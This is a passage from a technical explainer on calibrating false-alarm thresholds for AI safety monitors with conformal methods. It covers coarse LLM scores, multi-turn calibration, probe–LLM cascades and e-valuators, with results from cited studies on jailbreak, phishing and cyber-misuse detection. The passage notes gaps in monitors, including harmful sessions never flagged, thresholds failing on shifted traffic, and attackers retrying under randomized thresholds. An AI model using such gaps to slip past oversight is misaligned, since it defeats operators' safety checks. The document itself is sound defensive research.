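Suppose the operator can spare 5,000 minutes of review a day on false alarms, or 0.05 minutes per conversation, and no review takes longer than 30 minutes. With 10,000 reference conversations, reviewing the harmless ones above the threshold can take at most (10,001 × 0.05) − 30, or about 470 minutes. Reviewers only need to time themselves on the highest-scoring conversations, since the rest fall below the threshold and aren't counted.

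Some natural losses break the condition that raising the threshold never increases the loss. Suppose a monitor withholds single sentences from an answer, and the loss is the share of withheld sentences that were harmless. At a threshold of 0.7 it withholds one harmful and one harmless sentence, so the loss is 0.5. At 0.8 it withholds only the harmless one, and the loss rises to 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its upper bound *B*, whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with the worst value it takes at that threshold or any higher one, but this can make the threshold very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with making the same replacement in the average loss instead of in each conversation's loss. The second method is less cautious,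 but its guarantee holds only in the limit of very large samples.

### How far one reference set can miss

The 1% in the proof is an average over both new conversations and the reference sets the operator might have drawn. In practice, the operator draws one set and keeps its threshold for months. If that set happens to contain too few high-scoring conversations, the threshold will be too low until someone recalibrates.

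The size of this error has an exact distribution if the conversations are independent draws from one population. Replacing each score with the share of harmless traffic that scores below it spreads harmless conversations evenly between 0 and 1. The 999 reference conversations cut that interval into 1,000 gaps, which differ in length but average 1/1,000. The realised false alarm rate is the total length of the ten gaps above the 990th point, which follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. Its mean is 1%, and 95% of reference sets give a rate between about 0.48% and 1.7%. The assistant's reviewers could therefore get about 480 to 1,700 false flags a day, even though the operator followed the rule correctly and the traffic never changed.

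*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the tail determines how often an operator draws a reference set that gives too high a false-flag rate. With 999 conversations, about 46% of sets give a realised rate above 1%. An operator who promises reviewers "no more than 1,000 false flags a day" based on the conformal rule will therefore break that promise with almost half of the reference sets they might draw.

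The standard deviation of the realised rate is √(α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2)). Relative to the target, that is roughly 1/√(α*n*), so precision depends on how many reference scores lie above the threshold. Ten scores give a relative error of about 32%, and a hundred give about 10%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes. That is reasonable for a 10% target, where the realised rate will usually be between about 8% and 12%. For a 1% target, only about ten of the 1,000 scores lie above the threshold, so the relative error is about 32%.

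Angelopoulos and colleagues measured the spread on image models, with a target of missing 10% of true pixels or objects. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, a system that outlines growths in medical images missed 9.87% on average with 1,000 calibration images, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. An object-recognition system with 4,000 calibration images missed 9.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. The tasks differ, but the spread roughly halved with four times the data, as the formula predicts.

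The Beta distribution needs a stronger assumption than the 1% average does. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that exchangeability is enough for the average, but the realised rate settles near the target in large samples only if the examples are independent draws. A reference set dominated by a few heavy users doesn't meet that condition.

### A guarantee for most reference sets

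An operator who needs protection against an unlucky draw of reference data can instead require that the realised rate be at most α for at least 95% of reference sets. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, traces this kind of guarantee to Samuel Wilks, who in 1941 used ranked observations to set limits that would contain a given share of a population with a given confidence.

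The threshold has to be somewhat higher, and the binomial distribution determines by how much. The ideal threshold is the score that exactly 1% of harmless traffic exceeds. Its value is unknown, but each of the 999 reference conversations has a 1% chance of scoring above it, so about ten should. If the operator picks the 995th score, four reference scores lie above the chosen threshold. If that threshold is too low, meaning below the ideal one, then at most four reference scores lie above the ideal one. The probability of that is 2.9%, within the 5% allowed. With the 994th score, the limit is five scores instead of four, and the probability is 6.7%, which is too high.

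The table compares the two rules for a 1% target, assuming all 100,000 daily conversations are harmless. The last column is lower because the stricter rule flags fewer conversations on average, to guard against bad luck in the reference sample.

| Reference conversations | Threshold for 1% on average | False flags a day, for 95% of reference sets | Threshold for 1% with 95% confidence | Average false flags a day with the stricter rule |
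|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 3rd-highest score | 210 to 2,400 | highest score | 330 |
| 999 | 10th-highest | 480 to 1,700 | 5th-highest | 500 |
| 10,000 | 100th-highest | 810 to 1,200 | 84th-highest | 840 |

With 999 conversations, the stricter rule leaves half of the allowed false alarms unused, so the monitor misses harmful conversations that a looser rule would have caught. With 10,000, it leaves 16% unused. An operator whose reviewers can handle a few hundred extra conversations may prefer the average guarantee, but it would be less suitable if each flag suspended a user's account.

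*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the stricter rule for general losses. For each possible threshold, the operator computes an upper confidence bound on the true loss, a figure that the true loss exceeds with probability at most 5%. The operator then takes the lowest threshold at which this bound is below α and stays below α at every higher threshold. The chosen threshold is too low at most 5% of the time, even though the operator checks many bounds, because this error can happen only if the bound at the ideal threshold is wrong.

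The choice of bound can matter more than the choice of guarantee. The simplest bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) to the observed rate, where *n* is the number of reference conversations and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 10,000 conversations and δ = 5%, it adds 1.22 percentage points, so no threshold can meet a 1% target, even one with no reference scores above it. The operator would need about 15,000 conversations before any threshold could meet the target. Bates and colleagues include this bound only as an illustration and recommend the exact binomial calculation whenever the loss is 0 or 1. With the same 10,000 conversations, δ and target, that calculation allows up to 83 reference scores above the threshold.

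Schirmer and colleagues tested both guarantees on monitors that score an answer as the model writes it. Both kept false alarms under control. Monitors using the average guarantee caught more wrong answers to mathematics problems, as expected from their lower threshold. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the high-probability version when a single violation would be serious and calibration data are plentiful.

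The choice stops mattering when data are very plentiful. Of the 700,000 scores from a week of silent running, about 7,000 would lie above a 1% threshold. If the scores were independent, the realised rate would be within about 0.02 percentage points of the target for 95% of such samples. The 70 or so harmful conversations in the week's data would shift the rate by less than that. The finite-sample corrections matter for operators who must pay people to label every reference example, want a much lower target, or need a threshold for a small group of users.

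### The smallest usable sample

An operator can't set a threshold above the highest reference score without making assumptions about unseen scores. This sets a minimum sample size. For the average guarantee, the position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ must not exceed *n*, which requires at least 99 conversations for a 1% target and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the position is past the end of the list, and only a threshold that flags nothing keeps the guarantee.

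For 95% confidence the floor is higher. Even the highest reference score is too low a threshold if all *n* conversations happened to fall in the lower 99% of harmless traffic. Each does so with probability 0.99, so all of them do with probability 0.99ⁿ. In general, the operator needs

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 5%, or *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α).

This gives 299 conversations for a 1% target and 2,995 for 0.1%. A handy approximation is 3/α.

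Paradžik (2026) also arrives at 299 and points out that the sample size depends much more on the share of data to cover than on the confidence. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% at a 1% target increases the sample size from 299 to 688, while cutting the target to 0.1% multiplies the sample size by ten.

If the sample is the minimum size, a single conversation can determine the threshold, such as a harmful one that reviewers mistook for harmless. The operator needs 473 conversations to allow one reference score above the threshold at 95% confidence and a 1% target.

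### Tied and coarse scores

The proof assumed that no two scores are equal, but an LLM monitor that grades conversations with whole numbers from 0 to 10 produces many ties. Suppose that of 10,000 harmless reference conversations, 20 score 10, 50 score 9 and 300 score 8. The hundredth-highest score is 8, so the monitor flags everything above 8, which is 70 of the reference conversations, or 0.7%. Flagging the 8s too would raise the rate to 3.7%, and no threshold gives a rate in between.

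Even when scores tie, the false alarm rate is guaranteed to stay below the target, but it can fall far below. If 2% of harmless conversations scored 10, the threshold would be 10 and the monitor would never flag anything. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that the shortfall is at most 1/(*n* + 1) plus the probability that a new score equals one of the reference scores. On a scale with eleven values, that probability is close to 1, so the bound isn't useful.

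Ties also make it important whether the code flags scores "above" or "at or above" the threshold. With finely graded scores, the two rules flag nearly the same number of outputs. In the example, the first gives 700 false flags a day and the second gives 3,700.

The operator can flag exactly 1% by flagging all the 9s and 10s and a random tenth of the 8s. But two users with identical conversations could then get different treatment, which is hard to justify to the one whose conversation went to review. A finer score is better if the operator can get one, for example by averaging several runs of the judge.

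### ConformalGuard

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured how much these issues matter when language models screen email. They assembled 39,935 emails from public collections, about half of them phishing or spam. They used 26,202 to train a classifier, 3,742 for validation and 2,000 legitimate ones as reference data. They tested on the remaining 7,991, of which 3,911 were legitimate. Three models scored each email from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it was. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, for the task. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had no special training and gave a probability when asked.

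For each model they set a 1% threshold in four ways. The first three used the validation set: one on the raw scores, one after temperature scaling and one after isotonic regression. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression are standard methods for making stated probabilities match frequencies. Temperature scaling stretches or compresses all the probabilities with a single parameter, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases from scores to probabilities. The fourth threshold was conformal and used the 2,000 reference emails.

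| Scorer | Distinct scores | False alarms, raw threshold | Detection, raw threshold | False alarms, conformal | Detection, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling gave the same results as the raw threshold for all three models, and isotonic regression did so for the two general-purpose models. Neither method reorders the scores or separates emails with the same score. The general-purpose models gave only ten or eleven distinct scores, so the threshold falls between the same two scores before and after the adjustment. BERT's scores are finer, and isotonic regression raised its false alarm rate to 1.3%.

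The comparison probably makes the conformal rule look better than it is. Claude's raw threshold was supposed to flag at most 1% of the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set, or 17. A threshold with a true rate of 4% would flag about 68 of them, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. It seems more likely that the raw method flagged emails scoring exactly at the threshold, which included a whole block of ties. If so, a raw threshold that handled ties strictly might have done about as well. Bista and colleagues say that someone who knew the test labels could pick the same threshold by hand. The conformal rule's advantage is that it handles ties correctly and has a proof.

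A coarse scoring scale can reduce detection, as it did with GPT-4o. The available thresholds near the target gave false alarm rates of 0.1% and 1.5%, with none in between, and the guarantee required the lower one. Detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, and Bista and colleagues say they would reject the scorer for this purpose.

Breaking ties at random raised GPT-4o's detection to 80.0% with 1.1% false alarms, but the decision depended on the random number for 17.2% of emails. For 7.0% of emails, two runs with different random numbers disagreed. Averaging three randomly sampled GPT-4o answers gave 105 distinct scores and 73.2% detection at 0.5% false alarms. A single sampled answer gave 33 distinct scores but only 28.5% detection, worse than with the original ten distinct scores. More distinct scores help only if they carry information about the email, and averaging helped partly because it reduced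 noise.

*ConformalGuard* also uses the ranks to sort emails into four levels of response. For each email it computes a conformal p-value,

(1 + number of reference scores at or above the email's score) / (*n* + 1).

An email with a p-value above 10% passes without review. Between 1% and 10% it goes to an analyst, and between 0.5% and 1% it goes to a specialist. At 0.5% or below, the system blocks it automatically, and staff can undo the block. Flagging every email with a p-value of at most α is equivalent to using the conformal threshold, so at most 1% of legitimate emails should reach a specialist or be blocked. An email with a p-value of 0.5% may well be harmless if phishing is rare enough, because the p-value is not the probability that the email is legitimate.

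Bista and colleagues estimated the review workload by simulating an inbox with 2% phishing, using BERT as the scorer. The conformal threshold produced 58 false alarms per 10,000 emails, and the raw threshold produced 83. Both were within the 1% target, so the conformal threshold led to 25 fewer reviews because it was slightly stricter, not because of its guarantee.

### How many examples were enough in practice

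Bista and colleagues repeated the BERT test with smaller reference sets. The mean false alarm rate was 0.6% at every size, but its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails, 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000. They report a standard deviation of zero at 2,000, but only because they drew every set from the same 2,000 emails, so all sets of that size were identical. An operator who drew a fresh set of 2,000 should expect a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

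Some monitors also need examples to compute the score itself. The jailbreak detector in *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reads 15 numbers from a model's internal activations. It measures how far these are from the typical values for known harmless prompts and for known harmful ones, and flags a prompt that is far from both. To measure these distances, it has to estimate how the 15 numbers vary together.

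With 10 examples of each class, that estimate was poor, and the detector caught 79.3% of 164 jailbreak prompts. It caught 100% with 20 examples per class, 97.0% with 30, and 100% with 50 and with 100. For each sample size, Derya and Sunar reset the threshold on the test prompts so that the detector flagged 5% of the non-jailbreak prompts, so the experiment measures errors in the score but not in the threshold. Twenty examples per class may be enough to build such a score, but setting a 5% threshold with 95% confidence requires at least 59 more examples that were not used to build it.

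### Users, topics and new traffic

A 1% false alarm rate is measured per conversation, so it doesn't show how often a particular user is falsely flagged. Someone who has 40 ordinary conversations a month has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, if flags fall independently. A crime novelist may get one every week. Both cases are consistent with the guarantee, which averages over all users. If a flag has consequences for the user's account, the operator also needs to count false alarms per user.

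Topics have the same problem, as the chemists' 26% flag rate showed. The operator can give a topic its own threshold by applying the conformal rule only to harmless conversations on that topic. For advanced chemistry, the 50 or so conversations in a random sample of 10,000 are too few, even for the average guarantee. A separate threshold also may not be worthwhile, because one high enough to flag only 1% of harmless chemistry would miss more of the requests for help with chemical weapons, which the monitor is meant to catch. Splitting the traffic more finely doesn't produce a guarantee for each individual conversation. Hulsman notes that, when the task is to predict a number, a guarantee for every individual input is impossible without further assumptions, unless the predicted range may be infinitely wide.

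Exchangeability also fails when the new traffic comes from a different source than the reference data. Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold on legitimate emails from the energy company Enron and applied it to 801 legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, a public collection for testing spam filters. The false alarm rate was 2.1%, compared with 1.1% when the reference emails also came from SpamAssassin. Claude's rate stayed below 1% in the same test, so the effect of a change in source depends on the scorer as well as the traffic. A stricter confidence level would not have been a principled fix for BERT's threshold, because the 95% accounts for random variation in drawing a reference set from the right population, and the Enron emails came from the wrong one.

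## Setting thresholds for whole conversations and chains of monitors

The conformal rule assumes that each output has one score. Many monitors instead score a conversation repeatedly as it grows, to stop harm before it is complete. Suppose the assistant's monitor scores every reply and each conversation has 20 replies. If the threshold flags 1% of harmless replies and the scores are independent, about 82% of harmless conversations (0.99²⁰) get no flags. The other 18% get at least one, so reviewers would open about 18,000 harmless conversations a day instead of 1,000.

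Scores within a conversation are rarely independent. If a novelist asks for help with a poisoning plot, the topic may raise the score of every reply, which concentrates false alarms in fewer conversations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold for any kind of dependence. If each of *n* steps has a false alarm rate of *p*, the chance of at least one false alarm in the conversation is between *p* and *np*. For 20 replies at 1%, the range is 1% to 20%. More data on single replies can't narrow it, so the operator has to measure false alarms on whole conversations.

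### Calibrating on the highest score

At least one reply in a conversation exceeds the threshold exactly when the highest-scoring reply does. The operator can therefore record the highest score in each harmless reference conversation and apply the conformal rule to those maxima. With 10,000 conversations of 20 replies each, the operator has 200,000 scores but only 10,000 maxima. For a 1% false-alarm rate per conversation, the threshold is the 100th-highest maximum. If whole conversations are exchangeable, the monitor has at most a 1% chance of flagging any reply in a new harmless conversation. This holds however the replies within a conversation depend on one another. If they were independent, this threshold would flag about 0.05% of single replies.

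An older remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the target by the number of steps. Each of the 20 replies gets a threshold with a target of 0.05%, so the total false alarm rate can't exceed 1%. Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compared this with calibrating on the maximum. They monitored an image generator over 18 steps for signs that it was reproducing a training image, with a false alarm target of 5%. For the two kinds of score they tried, the false alarm rates were 2.1% and 1.7% with Bonferroni thresholds, and 4.4% and 5.0% with the maximum. Scores at neighbouring steps tend to cross their thresholds together, so adding up the separate rates counts many false alarms more than once.

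Both methods caught over 99% of the copied images, so leaving some of the allowed false alarms unused reduced detection little there. It did delay detection for one of the scores, where calibrating on the maximum gave clearly earlier alarms. The Bonferroni correction also needs far more reference data. In this experiment it needed at least 359 harmless runs, while calibrating on the maximum needed at least 19. For the assistant's 20 replies and 1% target, the minimum would be 1,999 conversations instead of 99.

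Taking the maximum score over a run can make ties worse, because a harmless run has many chances to reach the top of a coarse scale. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes monitors for LLM agents that sort an unfinished run into a limited number of risk levels. With a false alarm target of 10%, 25 of 48 trained monitors raised no alarms on the test runs. Flagging even the highest risk level would have exceeded the target, because too many successful reference runs had reached that level at some point.

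### Conversations of different lengths

The reference conversations must be about as long as the live ones. Suppose the operator sets a threshold that falsely flags 1% of conversations with five replies, and live conversations then grow to 20 replies. If replies are independent, each new conversation is equivalent to four of the old ones, so the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If live conversations are shorter than the reference ones, the threshold is too high and the monitor misses harm that a lower threshold would catch.

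Reference conversations must also be complete. If an earlier monitor halted some of them, or the operator exported the logs while some were still in progress, the highest score might have come later. The recorded maxima would then be too low, and so would the threshold.

Even when the reference data has the right mix of conversation lengths, long conversations are more likely to be falsely flagged than short ones. At a threshold that flags 0.05% of single replies, a conversation with five independent replies has a 0.25% chance of a false flag, and one with 100 has a 4.9% chance. The operator can't fix this with a separate threshold for long conversations, because nobody knows early on how long a conversation will last.

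The threshold can vary with the reply number, which is useful if the scores of harmless conversations tend to rise as they go on. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, describes such a threshold. At each step, it lies above the average score of successful runs by a margin that depends on the spread of scores at that step. A conformal calculation then raises or lowers the whole curve so that a successful run has about the intended probability of staying below it throughout. For its own probe, the paper used the simpler method of calibrating on each run's maximum score.

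The operator also has to decide what counts as one case. An agent may retry a task several times, and a user may have 40 conversations a month. If one flag is enough to suspend an account, the relevant score is the user's highest for the whole month, and the operator needs at least 99 harmless users to set a 1% threshold.

Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out a malicious instruction it had read in a tool's output. He treated ten attempts at the same task as one case and calibrated on the highest score in each case. The probe gave a random unsafe attempt a higher score than a random safe one 92% of the time. Yet at a threshold meant to raise false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Thresholds meant for 10% gave false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases, depending on what information the monitor used. Calibrating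 on the highest score corrected for the number of attempts but couldn't correct for the mismatch between calibration and test cases. In a second experiment, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases. Even a 10% target needs 29 at 95% confidence, so he set no threshold.

### A single threshold on unfinished answers

Schirmer and colleagues calibrated one threshold per monitor for answers that an LLM was still writing. Unlike the assistant's scores, theirs measure safety, so a low score is suspicious. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where the score falls below the threshold. A safe answer causes a false alarm if its lowest score is below the threshold, so the calibration uses each answer's lowest score instead of its highest.

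They chose the highest threshold that kept false alarms within the target, using conformal risk control for one version of the monitor and an upper confidence bound for the other. With 999 safe answers and a 1% target, the conformal version would set its threshold at the tenth-lowest of the answers' minimum scores.

The first test used solutions to problems from MATH, a mathematics dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Another model, o3-mini, compared the final answers with the correct ones. The safety score came from a process reward model, which is trained to judge each step of a solution.

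The other two tests concerned harmful content. Anthropic's red-teaming data contain conversations in which testers tried to make an LLM misbehave, with a rating of how successful each attempt was. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, scored these conversations after every turn. FineHarm contains single exchanges, and a small model fine-tuned on FineHarm's training examples scored them token by token.

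False alarms stayed within the target throughout, and detection depended mostly on the score. The detection rate was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the scoring model had trained on similar examples, but stayed below 80% with Llama Guard on the red-teaming conversations. On MATH, the alarms for wrong solutions came about halfway through on average.

Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the lowest token probability in each step as the safety score for Mistral's solutions. This score takes almost no extra computation because an LLM already computes each token's probability as it writes, and an improbable token may be a sign of uncertainty. Near a false alarm target of 30%, monitors with this score caught about half of the wrong solutions, whereas those with the process reward model caught more than 90%.

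These detection rates don't apply to the assistant, where a 30% target would produce 30,000 false flags a day. The token-probability experiment tested targets from 5% to 50%, and detection would be lower at 1%.

### Adding up evidence over several steps

A single threshold considers only the most suspicious step. Ten mildly suspicious replies count for no more than one, though together they may be stronger evidence. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, introduced a method that combines all the scores so far. After each step it computes the ratio

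*M*ₜ = (probability of these scores in a failing run) / (probability of these scores in a successful run),

and it flags the run if the ratio becomes large enough.

Suppose 10% of replies in harmless conversations and 30% in harmful ones score above 0.5, and scores are independent within each kind of conversation. A reply above 0.5 multiplies the likelihood ratio of harmful to harmless by 3. Any other reply multiplies it by 70/90, or about 0.78. Five consecutive replies that each score 0.6 raise the ratio from 1 to 243, although none of them would exceed a threshold of 0.83.

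In a harmless conversation the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which is 1. The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. This result, Ville's inequality, means that flagging at a ratio of 100 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 1%, however long the conversation lasts. Anytime-valid tests for changes in a stream of traffic use the same inequality.

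The real probabilities are unknown, so the e-valuator estimates the ratio from labelled runs. For each step, it trains a simple classifier that predicts from the scores so far whether the run will fail. Errors in these estimates can break the guarantee from Ville's inequality, so Sadhuka and colleagues use only half of the labelled runs to learn the ratio. They use the other half to set a threshold, based on the highest ratio that each successful run reaches. This is again calibration on the maximum, but it uses the ratio instead of the raw score, and its guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%, instead of on average.

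The tests covered six sets of mathematics problems and general questions. The table gives the results for a false alarm target of 40% on HotpotQA, whose questions need several searches. Claude Haiku 3.5 supplied the scores by stating a probability of success after each action.

| Rule for stopping a run | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of success falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
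| Ratio crosses a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Stated probability crosses a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Ratio crosses a calibrated threshold (the e-valuator) | 31% | 78% |

The third rule is nearly the same as the single threshold that Schirmer and colleagues recommend. It caught less than half as many failing runs as the e-valuator, but the two detection rates aren't directly comparable because the rule stopped only 12% of successful runs when it was allowed to stop 40%. Tied scores are a likely cause of that shortfall, since LLMs that state probabilities in words tend to use only a few values, as GPT-4o did in the email experiment. A ratio built from several such values has fewer ties.

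Ties can't fully explain the e-valuator's advantage, because it also did better on MATH, where a process reward model gave finely graded scores. At a 30% target, it stopped failing solutions after 5.5 steps on average, while the alternatives took at least 6.8.

Schirmer and colleagues compared the methods and got a different result. On MATH, their confidence-bound monitor, the more cautious of the two, caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated e-valuator. The e-valuator with Ville's threshold caught the most at low false alarm targets, but it exceeded the 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions. The calibrated e-valuator had the highest detection rate on the red-teaming conversations, and the single thresholds had the highest on FineHarm. The single thresholds raised alarms earlier on all three datasets.

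Differences in score quality probably explain much of the disagreement. If a verifier reliably detects wrong steps, one low score is enough, and waiting for more evidence only delays the alarm. With a less reliable verifier, such as Llama Guard, it is worth combining several weak signals. The delay figures also favour single thresholds somewhat because they average only over the answers each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches hard cases late looks slower than one that misses them.

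For the assistant, the single threshold is easier to set because the operator needs only harmless conversations. The e-valuator also needs harmful ones to learn the ratio, and a random sample contains hardly any. The operator could use red-teamers' conversations instead. If these differed from real attacks, the ratio would be less useful, but the threshold on harmless maxima would still limit false alarms.

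### A cheap monitor in front of an expensive one

Having a second LLM read every conversation can double the cost of running an assistant. A probe is far cheaper because it reuses activations the assistant has already computed, but it's usually less accurate. A cascade combines them by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe clears every conversation that scores below the lower threshold and flags every one above the upper. The LLM reads only those in between.

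Kramár and colleagues built such a cascade for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. It made the fewest errors when it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to the main figure, although an appendix says about 3%. At that setting, its weighted error was lower than with the probe or Flash alone, but the confidence intervals were wide. For the assistant, 8% would mean the LLM reads 8,000 conversations a day instead of 100,000.

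To choose the thresholds, they started with the LLM deciding every prompt. They then handed prompts over to the probe from both ends of its ranking, letting it clear the lowest-scoring prompts and flag the highest-scoring ones. Each handover saves an LLM call and changes the weighted error, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The two ends don't affect each other, so the procedure always makes the handover that adds the least error per call saved. The error can fall at first because the probe is sometimes right where the LLM is wrong.

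The setting with the lowest error is always one fixed pair of thresholds. An operator with a fixed budget for LLM calls might do slightly better by choosing at random between two pairs, but an attacker could then repeat a request until the more lenient pair came up. The published cascade results come from trying many thresholds on the test data itself, so they look somewhat better than results on new data would.

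A cascade raises a false alarm when the probe flags a harmless conversation outright, or when the probe is uncertain and the LLM flags it. Suppose that 0.2% of harmless conversations score above the probe's upper threshold, 8% fall in the uncertain band, and the LLM flags 5% of those in the band. The total false alarm rate is 0.2% + 8% × 5%, or 0.6%. The operator has to measure the 5% on harmless conversations from the band, because they look more suspicious than ordinary ones. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, Flash flagged only 0.3% of ordinary short coding prompts but 14.1% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, which are more likely to end up in the band.

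Harmful conversations that score below the lower threshold never reach the LLM. If 10% of harmful conversations score that low, the cascade can catch at most 90% of them, however good the LLM is.

The conformal rule can cover the whole cascade if the operator first fixes the probe's two thresholds using data outside the reference set. Each reference conversation then gets one combined score, which is 0 if the probe clears it, 1 if the probe flags it, and the LLM's score if the probe's score falls between the two thresholds. The operator applies the conformal rule to these combined scores. In the example, 0.2% of harmless conversations have a combined score of 1, which leaves about 0.8 percentage points of the 1% target for the LLM.

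Kramár and colleagues deliberately set their probes' thresholds on validation data from a different distribution than their test data. The ordinary prompts were unrelated to coding in the validation set and all about coding in the test set. The test set also included very long prompts, conversations with several turns and jailbreaks, none of which appeared in the validation set. They wanted to know how well the thresholds would work on traffic unlike the data used to set them, which is closer to what happens after launch than testing on similar data from a random split.

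The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to such a test, and some thresholds did badly. One linear probe, which tracked a moving average of token scores, flagged 1.0% of short coding prompts, 13.6% of very long ones and 75.4% of harmless multi-turn discussions about security.

### Separate thresholds for requests and assistance

Cascades are useful because most probes are less accurate than an LLM. Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI tried to make a probe that is accurate enough on its own in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). Their probe has about 350,000 parameters, reads the activations of the company's model Beam at every token, and keeps a running memory of the conversation. For the training data, an LLM-based judge divided agent sessions into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and labelled over a million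 of them as harmful or harmless.

The probe watches users' requests and the model's assistance, and harmless chunks of the two kinds have different distributions of scores. With one shared threshold, most of the false alarms could come from one kind. Alfano and colleagues therefore set the thresholds in two steps:

1. They found a starting threshold for requests that flagged 5% of harmless request chunks, and another for assistance that flagged 5% of harmless assistance chunks.
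2. They moved both thresholds by the same amount, the offset, until the monitor flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions.

The second step matters because a session has about 19 scored chunks. If each harmless chunk had an independent 5% chance of a flag, more than 60% of harmless sessions would contain a false alarm. If the starting thresholds are 2.0 for requests and 0.5 for assistance, an offset of 1.5 raises them to 3.5 and 2.0. To find the offset, the researchers subtract the matching starting threshold from each chunk's score, which makes the two kinds of chunk comparable, and then calibrate on the highest result in each session.

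They compared the probe with text monitors, including one that used the LLM Kimi K3 to give every chunk a score from 0 to 100. They set thresholds for both in the same way, at targets of 1% and 5% of harmless validation sessions. These are the results on the test sessions:

| | Probe, 1% target | Kimi K3, 1% target | Probe, 5% target | Kimi K3, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 65.0% | 27.7% | 93.1% | 72.7% |
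| Harmless chunks flagged | 1.6% | 0.9% | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 80.2% | 64.9% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 1.0% | 1.2% | 5.4% | 5.9% |

At the 5% target, the probe flagged 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 flagged 72.7%, but they were almost equal at identifying which sessions contained harm. Flagging more of the harmful chunks is useful for interrupting the model at the right moment, but it makes little difference to an operator who only sends whole sessions to reviewers. At the assistant's 1% target, the choice of monitor matters to that operator too, because the probe flagged 80.2% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 flagged 64.9%.

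The comparison also gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on labels from the same judging process that labelled the test set, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. Some of Kimi K3's errors may be disagreements with the judge about how the policy applies to borderline cases.

The probe's alarms were often prompt. At the 5% target, it first flagged 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful test sessions during the first harmful chunk, 279 before it and 795 after it. It never flagged the other 168. Some of the early flags may be correct, since many supposedly harmless chunks in harmful sessions looked harmful when the researchers read them.

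The false alarm rate varied widely between sources, as it did with the chemistry questions. At the 5% target, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions generated by an automated attacker, 6.9% of those from real deployments, and 19.3% of those from the security company Gray Swan, though the last estimate is very imprecise. On a separate collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged only 0.56%. The validation sessions were mostly about security and hard to judge, so a threshold set to flag 5% of the harmless ones flagged a much smaller share of ordinary coding sessions.

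### Dividing one false alarm budget

An operator may run separate monitors for weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and flag a conversation if any of them does. If each threshold allows a 1% false alarm rate, the combined rate can be as high as 3%, or 3,000 conversations a day. *ReAP* (2026) gives the same kind of bound for a system that combines a failure detector with a failure predictor. If each has a false alarm rate of at most α, the combined rate is only guaranteed to be at most 2α. *ReAP* measures the combined rate on held-out data instead of guaranteeing it.

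The operator can guarantee a total false-alarm rate of at most 1% by dividing that 1% among the monitors. The shares can be unequal. The weapons monitor might get 0.6%, the cyberattack monitor 0.3% and the fraud monitor 0.1%, because a missed weapons request could do the most damage. The total stays within 1% even if the monitors' errors are related. A smaller share requires more reference data. The fraud monitor would need at least 999 harmless conversations, compared with 99 for a 1% share.

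Dividing the budget leaves some of it unused when monitors flag the same harmless conversations. Suppose the three thresholds together flag only 0.7% of harmless conversations. The operator could allow another 300 false flags a day and would catch more harm by doing so. One solution is to increase all three shares by the same factor, here about 1.4, until the monitors together flag 1%.

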